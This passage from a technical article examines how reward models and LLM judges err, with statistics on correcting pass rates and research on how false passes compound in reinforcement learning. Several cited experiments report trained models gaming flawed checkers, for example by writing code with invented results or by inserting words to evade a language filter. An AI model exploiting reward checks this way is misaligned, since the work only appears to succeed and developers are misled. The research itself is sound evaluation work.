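| Coherence | 950 | 50 | 98% | 10% | 93.6% |
| Average | | | 91% | 65% | 88.4% |

The model catches only 5 of the 50 incoherent answers, a failure that doesn't show in its average overall accuracy of 88.4%. It doesn't show in the overall accuracy for each attribute either, because coherence has the highest figure of the four. Catching all 50 would raise the average by only 1.1 points.

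Averaging the four attributes' accuracies on negatives gives 65%, which signals a problem, but a model that was mediocre on all four could also average 65%. Pooling the verdicts before computing accuracy hides the problem more. The model matches 1,005 of the 1,250 negative labels across the four attributes, so its pooled accuracy on negatives is 80.4%. Coherence contributes only 50 of those labels, so it barely affects the pooled figure.

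Real attributes differ in class balance too. Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 have a published mean of 3.64 and a standard deviation of 0.65, so their average squared distance from the top rating of 4 is 0.36² + 0.65² = 0.55. An answer rated 2 or lower has a squared distance of at least 4, so at most 14% of the answers (0.55/4) can be rated that low, and the true share may be much smaller. A random sample with plenty of unhelpful answers may therefore have too few incoherent ones to measure accuracy on negatives. Each attribute needs its own two-by-two table, with enough examples of the rarer label.

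### Ranking, level and verdict

When annotators give ratings instead of yes/no labels, "agreement" can mean that a model ranks the outputs in the same order as they do, scores them at the same level, or passes the same ones. In the example below, annotators and three models score four outputs from 0 to 4, and a score of 3 or more is a pass. Spearman's correlation compares the rankings and equals 1 if they are identical.

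| | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D | Spearman correlation | Average gap | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| Model X | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 4 |
| Model Y | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4 of 4 |
| Model Z | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 |

Model X ranks the outputs perfectly but passes all of them, because its scores are too high at the bottom of the scale. Model Y has the worst ranking but the best verdicts, because it confuses only outputs on the same side of the threshold. Model Z is closest to the annotators' ratings but confuses the two outputs next to the threshold. Raising the threshold to 3.3 corrects all of model X's verdicts, but no threshold gets more than three of model Z's verdicts right.

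#### A reward with the right ranking and the wrong level

In *CogEvol*, Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce teaching materials, including interactive web pages. Their reward for the web pages combines an LLM judge's grades, based on screenshots, with the results of software that operates the page's controls in a browser. It doesn't use a trained reward model. To check this reward, they collected human ratings of 128 pages on a scale from 0 to 5. Each rating was a single score covering design, interaction, teaching value and scientific correctness.

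The Spearman correlation between the reward and the ratings was 0.749, so the rankings were fairly similar, but the reward was higher on average. With both scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rater's greater use of the low end of the scale. The paper refers to "the rater", and if there was only one, the data can't show whether the reward is lenient or that person is strict. Either way, a developer who wants to reject bad pages can't use the same threshold on both scales.

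The correlation may also overstate how well the reward ranks pages during training. The 128 pages came from eight prompts and two models, a weak small one and a stronger large one, but the reinforcement learning compares pages that one model generated for one prompt. If the rater preferred every page from the large model to every page from the small one, a reward that gave all the large model's pages one score and all the small model's pages a lower one would have a Spearman correlation of 0.87, even though it could not rank pages from the same model. Computing the correlation separately for each prompt and model would show whether the overall figure is overstated, although the results would be noisy with only eight pages in each group.

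Describing each grade more clearly in the judge's instructions lowered its grades sharply but improved its agreement with the human ranking only moderately. Under an earlier version of the instructions, 500 pages from one model averaged 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% received the top score. With the clearer descriptions, the average fell to 3.54 and the share of top scores to 3%. The Spearman correlation between the judge's combined grades and the human ratings rose from 0.672 to 0.741.

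The reward and the rater can also give a page different scores but agree on whether it passes. The software gave 18 of the 128 pages a reward of zero because they did not work, for example because none of their controls had any effect. The rater gave 13 of them some credit, but the 18 pages averaged only 0.32 out of 5, so at most two can have been rated 2.5 or higher. With a pass mark in the middle of the human scale, the rater would also have rejected nearly all of them.

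Tu and colleagues report how often the judge repeated its own grades, but not how well its rankings agreed with people's on each dimension, which would require separate human ratings of layout, correctness and so on. When the judge graded 500 pages three times each, all three grades matched on 81% of the pages for layout but on only 56% for scientific correctness. Low consistency limits how well a judge can agree with people, but a consistent judge can still disagree with them, because it may give the same wrong grade every time.

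### Does a score measure what its name says?

A reward model's correctness scores can agree with human ratings of correctness without measuring correctness. In HelpSteer2, the human ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so a model that gave the human helpfulness ratings as its correctness scores would have the same correlation with the correctness ratings. If it gave them as its verbosity scores, the correlation with the verbosity ratings would be only 0.06. High agreement on verbosity is therefore better evidence that a model has learned the attribute than equally high agreement on correctness.

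According to Wang and colleagues, the link is close because almost all the answers are coherent, so factual errors largely determine how helpful they are. This explanation is plausible and fits the weaker correlation of 0.853 in an older data set with less coherent answers. But annotators may also have let a general impression of each answer influence both ratings, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

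#### ArmoRM's 19 scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM to make reward models easier to interpret. It gives each answer 19 scores, and a gating layer weights them according to the prompt. For example, safety should get a large weight when a prompt could elicit dangerous instructions, but not when the prompt is a mathematics problem.

The researchers found that most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity. They corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

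corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each score so that its rank correlation with verbosity became zero on one reference data set, but the correlation may reappear on other data. The correction also relies on the model's own verbosity score, so it works only as well as that score measures verbosity. Where longer answers are better, the correction removes part of a legitimate difference between scores.

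The model's documentation page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, lists all 19 scores. Labels such as "helpfulness" reveal little about what the scores measure. Two scores are for helpfulness, one learned from HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2) and the other from a data set called UltraFeedback. The ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, not from people, and the honesty and truthfulness scores are also based on them. If the honesty score agreed with those ratings, it would therefore be agreeing with GPT-4, not with human annotators.

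In the documentation's example, a request for synonyms of "beautiful", the score with the largest weight is "code-complexity", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains any code. This can happen because the gating layer learned from preference pairs, and its training rewarded any combination of scores that ranked the pairs correctly, whether or not the scores' names made sense. One example can't establish how common this is, but it is enough to show that a developer can't read the weights as an explanation of why an answer scored well.

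ArmoRM got 89.0 on RewardBench with its combined score, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model the researchers built it from. A reward model can thus rank answers accurately overall even if some of its attribute scores don't measure what their names suggest. This may not matter to developers who use only the combined score, but those who want to use the individual scores to reject unsafe or dishonest answers have to check each one against human labels for that attribute.

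#### Regressing rewards on features of the text

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tried to find out what a reward model with a single score rewards. They studied an open model that OpenAssistant had trained partly on 160,800 pairs of conversations, in which annotators had chosen the more helpful or less harmful one. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for the presence of 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended goals of the training. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were features the model might have learned to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted the equation

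reward = constant for the prompt + sum over all features of (β × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The coefficient β estimates how much the reward rises when a text has the feature and all the other features stay the same.

For harmlessness, β was 2.09, on a scale where rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on these pairs, had a β of −0.85. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the model toward the intended goals, but the model still rewarded eloquence.

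The coefficients can only be as accurate as the labels. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them, and they warn of circularity when language models assess each other. This may be a problem in their data. The reward model ranked 26% of the pairs against the annotators' choice, even though it had trained on those pairs. Where both versions of the reward model contradicted the annotators, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with them. Perhaps the human labels were wrong in the pairs where both versions disagreed with them, or perhaps the two models share a misunderstanding, and labels from GPT-4 Turbo can't show which.

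Regression also can't separate features that nearly always occur together, because each β estimate depends on texts that have one feature without the other. The researchers therefore dropped any feature if the others predicted more than 80% of its variation. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness predicts 89% of the variation in correctness (0.943²), so the same rule would exclude one of the two.

### Testing outputs on which two attributes diverge

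Developers need outputs that annotators rate differently on correctness and helpfulness to test whether a correctness score measures correctness. Suppose that annotators favor the same output on both attributes in 900 of 1,000 pairs and opposite outputs in the other 100. One model's correctness score copies the helpfulness ratings. Another model's score tracks correctness itself and is right in 90% of pairs of each kind.

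| | All 1,000 pairs | 900 pairs where the ratings agree | 100 pairs where they diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies helpfulness | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Judges correctness | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy on the diverging pairs can distinguish the two models even though accuracy over all pairs can't. A score that mixes the two attributes would fall in between.

Outputs with clearly different ratings on two attributes are rare when the attributes are closely linked. The published means, standard deviations and correlation for HelpSteer2 imply that the average squared difference between an answer's correctness and helpfulness ratings is about 0.19. At most 19% of the answers can therefore have ratings that differ by a point or more, and at most 5% by two points or more. A random sample of 200 answers would contain no more than about ten with a difference of two points or more, so developers have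 to search a large rated set to find them.

Some answers with a high rating on one attribute and a low rating on the other will be annotator mistakes. New annotators should therefore rate the selected answers again, and the test should use their ratings.

Developers can also create diverging outputs by editing, for example by inserting a false date into an otherwise good answer. Revel and colleagues similarly had a language model rewrite 1% of their pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators' original choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong text rose by 13%. Editing gives developers as many test cases as they need, but annotators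 still have to confirm that each edit changed the intended attribute and no others.

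## What each kind of error does when the scores are used

Developers use a reward model's scores to measure a system or to train it. When the scores are used for measurement, false passes raise the system's apparent quality and false rejections lower it, so the two errors partly cancel. Training on the scores tends to make falsely passed outputs more common and falsely rejected ones rarer, so the errors don't cancel there.

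### Measuring a system by its pass rate

Suppose a developer runs a reward model on a system's outputs and reports the share that passes. With g as the true share of good outputs, the average pass rate follows the same formula as for the LLM judges of student feedback:

pass rate = g × a₊ + (1 − g) × (1 − a₋)

Collecting the terms that contain g gives a straight line whose slope is Youden's J, the sum of the two class accuracies minus one:

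pass rate = (1 − a₋) + J × g

The first term is the same for every system, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

difference in pass rates = J × difference in true shares

The reward model in the example of 1,000 outputs has a J of 0.960 + 0.253 − 1 = 0.213, so the pass rates it gives different systems differ by only about a fifth as much as their true pass rates.

| True share of good outputs | Average pass rate |
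|---|---|
| 0% | 74.7% |
| 50% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 91.7% |
| 90% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

When a system improves from 80% to 90% good outputs, its pass rate under the reward model rises by only about two points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about 200 outputs from each version of the system if humans label them, or about 2,300 from each if the reward model scores them.

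For this model, the pass rate equals the true share only at 94.9%. The model overrates every system whose true share is lower and underrates every system whose true share is higher.

### Correcting the pass rate

If we know the class accuracies, we can solve the equation for g:

estimated share of good outputs = (pass rate + a₋ − 1) / (a₊ + a₋ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges, and the algebra is the same for a trained reward model with a threshold. If the example model passes 91.7% of responses, the corrected pass rate is (0.917 + 0.253 − 1) / 0.213, or 80%.

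The estimate has two sources of uncertainty, because the pass rate comes from a sample of n scored outputs and the class accuracies come from a limited number of human labels. With m₊ positive and m₋ negative labels, and p for the pass rate,

standard error = (1 / J) × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × a₋(1 − a₋)/m₋ + g² × a₊(1 − a₊)/m₊ )

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples but changes little here.

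With 1,000 scored outputs, the interval for the example runs from about 67% to 93%. Scoring more outputs narrows it only a little. Even with an unlimited number, it would run from about 70% to 90%, because the estimate of accuracy on negatives is based on 75 bad outputs and dividing by J magnifies its error almost fivefold. If annotators instead labeled 1,000 of the new system's outputs directly, the interval would be about 77.5% to 82.5%.

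So the correction is attractive mainly when developers can reuse one set of labels for many systems, or when the judge is very accurate. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on both classes needs at least 85% accuracy on each to beat direct human labeling with the same number of labels, even in the most favorable case, where half of the outputs are good. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

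The corrected intervals seem sound. In simulations of a judge with class accuracies of 90% and 70%, they contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost always missed it. On the Chatbot Arena data, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

#### When the correction fails

The correction still works if a new system has a different share of good outputs, as long as the class accuracies stay the same. The simpler method of subtracting a fixed number of points from every pass rate doesn't have this advantage. The example model's pass rate was 1.9 points too high on the original 1,000 outputs, but subtracting 1.9 points from its pass rate for the system with 80% good outputs would give an estimate of 89.8%.

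When J is close to zero, the correction divides by a very small number. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, rule out a J of exactly zero because the judge's verdicts would then carry no information about the true labels. A small J is also hard to estimate. For the example model, the 95% interval for J runs from about 0.11 to 0.31, so a true ten-point gain might be measured as anywhere from about one to three points.

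Feng and colleagues use the class accuracies to test whether a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They convert the limit into a rejection rate and subtract a margin for the uncertainty in both samples. If the limit is 10% bad outputs, the example model would reject 6.1% of the outputs of a system exactly at the limit. With 10,000 scored outputs and the 1,000 human labels, the margin lowers the maximum passing rejection rate to 4.8%, which corresponds to about 3.8% bad outputs. A system with 6% bad outputs would therefore usually fail the test, even though its failure rate is well below the limit.

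The correction can also be badly wrong if the class accuracies change from one system to another. Suppose the new system's faults are subtler, and the example model catches only 15% of them instead of 25.3%. If 80% of the outputs are good, the pass rate is 93.8%, and the correction estimates that 89.7% are good. This error wouldn't show up in the confidence interval, however narrow it was.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers used in training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that one checker's accuracy on negatives fell from 68% to 17% as the system it graded became stronger. Lee and colleagues suggest in a conference poster that if the accuracies depend on something measurable, such as response length, developers should estimate them and make the correction separately for short and long responses, then average the results. This doesn't help with differences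 that nobody has thought to measure.

### A quality gate that reported no faults

False passes can make a measured fault rate almost meaningless. One example involves an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand, a language-model system that searches the menu, fills a cart and places orders. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the agent's automated checks with human review of test conversations, most of which had five to nine customer messages. An LLM judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its service. A separate gate determined whether each conversation passed or failed.

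Human reviewers found nine recurring kinds of fault in a first batch, and the gate caught two of them. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 6% to 55%. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, which included the first batch, the gate did not fail any conversation, but reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The gate didn't use the LLM judge's scores, so these figures don't measure what the judge can recognize. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge filed 113 of those under brand voice because its grading instructions had no category for such problems.

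Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help when the reported fault rate is zero, because the corrected estimate is then zero or less. They conclude that a reported rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate. That holds for their gate, whose results hardly change with quality, but not in general. If developers knew that a judge flags 20% of faulty conversations, and it flagged none of 100, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 15% were faulty. The estimate fails when J is zero, whatever the reported count.

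For gates that do report some faults, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be three to six times the reported one. A gate that catches 20% of faults and never raises a false alarm would report 10% when the true rate is 50%. This is only an illustration, because they didn't measure the false-alarm rate and their catch rate counts kinds of fault instead of conversations. The gate was also especially poor at catching faults that span several messages, which were more common in the test conversations than they would be in ordinary traffic.

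### Why training multiplies false passes

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The system being trained writes several answers to one prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

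Suppose a system writes eight answers, two of them good, and each answer that passes earns a reward of 1. The table gives each answer's reward minus the average.

| | Good, passed | Good, falsely rejected | Bad, falsely passed | Bad, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +0.75 | | | −0.25 |
| One false pass | +0.625 | | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| One false rejection | +0.875 | −0.125 | | −0.125 |

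In a single step, both errors shift an answer's value by the same amount, 0.875. The false pass raises the bad answer's value from −0.25 to +0.625, and the false rejection lowers the good answer's value from +0.75 to −0.125.

Over many training steps, false passes reinforce themselves, while false rejections tend to die out. After a false pass, the system writes more answers like the one that passed, and if the reward model passes those too, they become more common still. A falsely rejected kind of answer becomes rarer, so the reward model has fewer chances to repeat the mistake, and the system can still earn rewards from other good answers.

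This argument holds only if the reward model's errors recur on similar outputs. If the errors are random, the system can't learn which bad answers will pass. The average reward is then the false pass rate for a bad answer and the false pass rate plus J for a good one. Subtracting the group average removes the false pass rate, so random errors of both kinds reduce the training signal to J times its error-free size, just as they reduce differences between systems.

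False rejections can still do lasting harm when good answers are scarce. If a system writes eight answers to a prompt and the reward model rejects the only good one, all eight rewards are zero and the system learns nothing from the prompt. False rejections can also fall mostly on hard problems, where the system has the most to learn. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest.

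### Experiments that vary the two errors separately

Most of the relevant experiments score answers with a program instead of a trained reward model. The program compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. This is convenient because researchers can add errors of one kind and still know which answers are right.

#### Random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes random errors mathematically and predicts that a system learns if J is above zero, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is below zero. As long as J is positive, the errors should mainly affect how fast the system learns. Gupta and Joshi report the results of the paper's training runs on programming problems. Without errors, the system scored 20.8. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes. The kind of error therefore mattered, but less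 than whether there were errors at all.

*Audit-First VAPO* (2026) found an even smaller difference in training that corrects for noise, with an accuracy of 71.8% when false passes were more common and 72.0% when false rejections were. The correction may have removed a larger difference. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One uses the rates of both errors to make the reward correct on average, as the Rogan-Gladen formula does for a pass rate. The other needs only the false rejection rate and was more stable under heavy noise.

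The theory doesn't fit every system. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate (J = 0.4).

#### Systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a checker err systematically and compared the effects. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an accurate checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

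False rejections mostly delayed improvement. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and then improved almost as usual. The researchers also had the checker reject every answer in English, which initially meant rejecting nearly all correct answers. One model switched to Chinese, the other inserted repetitive words that kept the software from detecting English, and both then improved at the task.

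False passes did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right number, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the models stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also leveled off below the normal result. But when the accepted word was "python", the models began writing code with invented results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

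Egashira and colleagues attribute the contrast to how common the rewarded behavior is at the start and whether it accompanies correct answers. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, but the pseudo-code replaced the arithmetic. Behavior that was rare and accompanied wrong answers usually faded before the model could exploit it.

The starting error rate did not predict the outcome well. The researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by limiting it to numbers on one side of the right answer. The checker then made fewer false passes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low. The more harmful checker would have scored better in an audit that reported only the two class accuracies.

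#### Errors that researchers did not insert

It is less clear how often ordinary false passes behave like the inserted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The models collected a steady amount of reward for wrong programs throughout training, but they still improved. Perhaps each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so the models had no general trick to learn.

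*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used language models to check programs and found that a checker can pass nearly all good programs and still give poor rewards. The paper says this doesn't establish that false passes are inherently worse than false failures. It had one training run per checker, and a fair comparison would need to vary one kind of error at a time on comparable outputs.

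Naturally occurring false rejections can also lower the final result. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a system trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.8, but it scored 54.5 when the researchers repaired the checker's false rejections.

Checkers differ in whether they tend to pass wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public code tests rejected 82–91% of wrong answers, a checker of logic puzzles 35–56%, and a language model judging its own mathematics 9–13%. The language model also rarely rejected a correct answer, so its few rejections were trustworthy, unlike its many passes. Trained reward models can err the other way. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, which passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

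Egashira's pattern appears with some learned rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that one system trained against an LLM judge learned to begin with "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept, and that 94% of its outputs consisted of those words. Another experiment used a process reward model's scores to reward whole solutions, and the trained system's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. These are strong examples, but researchers looking for failures may be more likely to publish them.

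### A safety judge used as a reward

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, checked a safety judge against human labels and then tracked how its errors affected training. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that gives a probability as its answer to a yes/no question about a response. Here the question was whether the response is harmful, so a harmful response has a negative label. The researchers used Jev as a reward model without training it on labels for this task.

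A verdict counted as confident if Jev gave either answer a probability of at least 93%. On 1,609 responses with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones, or 11.2%, and made no confident false alarms. About a fifth of the responses fell in the uncertain range. With 30 errors among roughly 1,300 confident verdicts, accuracy was 97.7%, which again hides a weakness on the rarer label, harmful responses.

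The researchers then trained two language models with up to eight billion parameters by GRPO. On prompts that asked for something harmful, the reward was usually one minus Jev's probability of harm. To track Jev's errors, they also used another safety model, Qwen3Guard, to classify every response. Their main measure, the passed-harm rate, was the share of responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labeled harmful and Jev passed with high confidence.

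The passed-harm rate fell in all 11 runs with the probability reward, and the fall was statistically significant in 7 of them. In the main run it fell by almost two thirds, from 1.48% to 0.54%. Harm that Jev could recognize usually fell faster than harm it missed, so Jev's misses made up a growing share of what remained, rising from 14% to 18% in the main run. A developer who looked only at this share might miss the overall fall and conclude that the system was learning to exploit Jev.

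With a yes/no reward from the same judge, the passed-harm rate rose significantly in both runs, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The trained models still did better than the original on a standard safety benchmark, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the benchmark alone would not have shown this increase.

One possible reason is that a yes/no reward gives a borderline pass as much credit as a clearly harmless response. It also gave all eight responses the same reward in 92% of the groups, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward, so the model learned from fewer prompts and made larger adjustments on those. But the researchers tried the yes/no reward in only two runs on one model, which is weak evidence for a general rule about such rewards.

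The measured change in harm also depends on the reference judge. When the researchers trained with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, they found no clear change in passed harm using Qwen3Guard as the judge. Using a second reference model, they found an increase in both runs, but it was significant in only one.

Human annotators found much less harm than Qwen3Guard did. They labeled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two probability-reward runs. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these that Qwen3Guard had flagged, and the final human label was harmful for 13.3% of those 60 (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The passed-harm rates above are therefore probably several times too high.

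The annotators also disagreed a lot, with an overall kappa of 0.21, and they never both labeled a confident pass as harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator, so many of Jev's apparent false passes may be cases on which people reasonably differ. The audit covered only the end of training, so it can't confirm that passed harm fell. That finding depends on the reference models making the same kinds of error throughout.

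### Does agreement predict the result of training?

Training a system with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers would like to choose one by its agreement with human labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works by using each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

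For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model wrote 16 responses, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred response in a pair with another of the 16. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the language model on these pairs by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models, without knowing which was which.

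The researchers correlated these results with many measures of each reward model's quality. On a set of human preferences, simple pairwise accuracy was the best predictor, while measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the outcome. The benchmark's overall correlation with trained performance was 0.77. It rose slightly to 0.80 when the researchers used a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. This fits the idea that training exploits weak spots, but with only nine models, the difference is far too small to establish it.

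The correlation of 0.77 is also imprecise because it comes from only nine models. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues tried many measures, and the best of many tends to look better than it is. The practical differences were modest too. The best of the trained models would win about 56% of votes against the worst, and four of the nine reward models produced a model that scored slightly below the untrained one.

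DPO is in one respect an easier test of a reward model than reinforcement learning. The reward model scores the responses once, before training starts, so the language model can't learn to produce new bad outputs that the reward model would score highly. In reinforcement learning it can, so agreement with annotators on a fixed set of outputs may predict less about the results of training. Frick and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other training methods.

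Two other papers argue that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained systems against different reward models in a synthetic setting, where another model supplied the true scores. Accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the quality of the trained systems, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different results. Razin and colleagues (2025) proved that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives a system's outputs nearly equal scores, and supported this with experiments on language models of up to eight billion parameters.

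Suppose two reward models both rank a good answer above a bad one, but the first scores them 0.51 and 0.50 and the second scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 100%, but the first gives the system 80 times less additional reward for preferring the good answer. GRPO largely evens this out by dividing by the standard deviation within each group. Other algorithms may not, so the same reward model can train a system well with one algorithm and slowly with another.

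## What reading a few scored samples can and cannot show

Human labels take time and money, so developers often check a reward model by reading a few scored outputs and judging whether the scores look right. This is a spot check if the readers have no sampling plan, have no labels made independently of the scores, and don't compute an agreement figure.

Even a small comparison can be a measurement. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people used an LLM judge's instructions to grade a sample of the outputs it had graded, without seeing its scores. On outputs from GPT models, the judge's average score was 3.85 and the raters' was 3.52. On outputs from Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The raters agreed only modestly with one another, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.39 depending on the task. Someone who just read through the scored outputs would probably have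 missed both the judge's leniency and the disagreement among the raters.

### Finding broken software and unforeseen faults

Spot checks work well when a single example settles the question. One unreadable reply proves that the software has a problem, whatever the error rate. Spot checks also find common faults quickly. If a fault affects a tenth of all outputs, a random sample of 20 includes at least one case 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20).

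Spot checks often reveal parsing errors, in which software fails to extract the score from a judge's reply. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained a language model against an LLM judge and gave an answer zero reward whenever the judge's reply had the wrong format. This rule is cautious, but it makes a formatting error look like a worthless answer in the reward statistics. Reading a few zero-reward answers alongside the judge's replies would show which of those zeros came from formatting errors.

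Reading samples also exposes unclear criteria and faults nobody had planned for. A reader would have noticed from just a handful of the coffee-ordering agent's judge's notes that it was recording cart problems under brand voice, whereas an agreement figure for brand voice would only have looked odd.

### Criteria change while people grade

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nine industry practitioners used a tool for building automated checks. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that best matched their marks. They worked out their grading criteria through the grading itself, even though they needed criteria to grade. Even those who had graded some outputs before writing criteria refined their criteria later, and participants went back and changed earlier grades.

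Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot settle all their criteria before judging any outputs. Nine people working on one task can't establish such a general claim, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same behavior. It also points out that people may be reacting to peculiarities of the outputs in front of them rather than discovering what they want. A controlled test could give two groups different outputs from the same system and compare the criteria they end up with. *RubricCraft* (2026) builds on criteria drift by deriving criteria automatically from the differences between several attempts at a task, but does not test the phenomenon.

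The changes aren't always improvements. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who graded language-model answers over three rounds tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged separate criteria into a few general impressions.

Early and late grades from the same session may follow different standards, so they are unsuitable for calculating agreement. They are still useful for improving the grading instructions before annotators label new outputs.

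### What twenty random outputs can miss

Like most of the LLM judges tested by Jain and colleagues, the example reward model misses about three quarters of bad outputs. Suppose a developer reads 20 random outputs it has scored. If the developer judges them all correctly, the chance of finding no bad outputs is 0.925^20, or about 21%, and the chance of finding no false passes (bad outputs the model passed) is 0.944^20, or about 32%.

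| Random outputs read | Bad outputs expected | Chance of no bad output | Chance of no false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 46% | 56% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 21% | 32% |
| 50 | 3.75 | 2% | 6% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

So almost a third of such spot checks would find no false passes. A sample without false passes is therefore only weak evidence of a good model. A model that catches 90% of bad outputs would produce such a sample 86% of the time (0.9925^20), about 2.7 times as often as the example model. A developer who initially considered the two models equally likely should then be only about 73% confident of having the better one.

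The developer also can't learn much about the false-pass rate from finding a false pass. If the sample contains two bad outputs, the example model would pass both 56% of the time, but a model that catches half of all bad outputs would still pass both 25% of the time.

People also tend to read too much into such samples. Shankar and colleagues cite a study in which people new to writing prompts rejected potentially good ones after a single failure. They cite another in which users thought equally accurate systems differed greatly in accuracy, depending on whether the errors were false positives or false negatives. A reader who is bothered more by false passes than by false rejections could therefore misjudge a model's accuracy even from a representative sample.

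#### The rule of three

If n random outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To derive this rule, let p be the true error rate. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the sample doesn't rule out:
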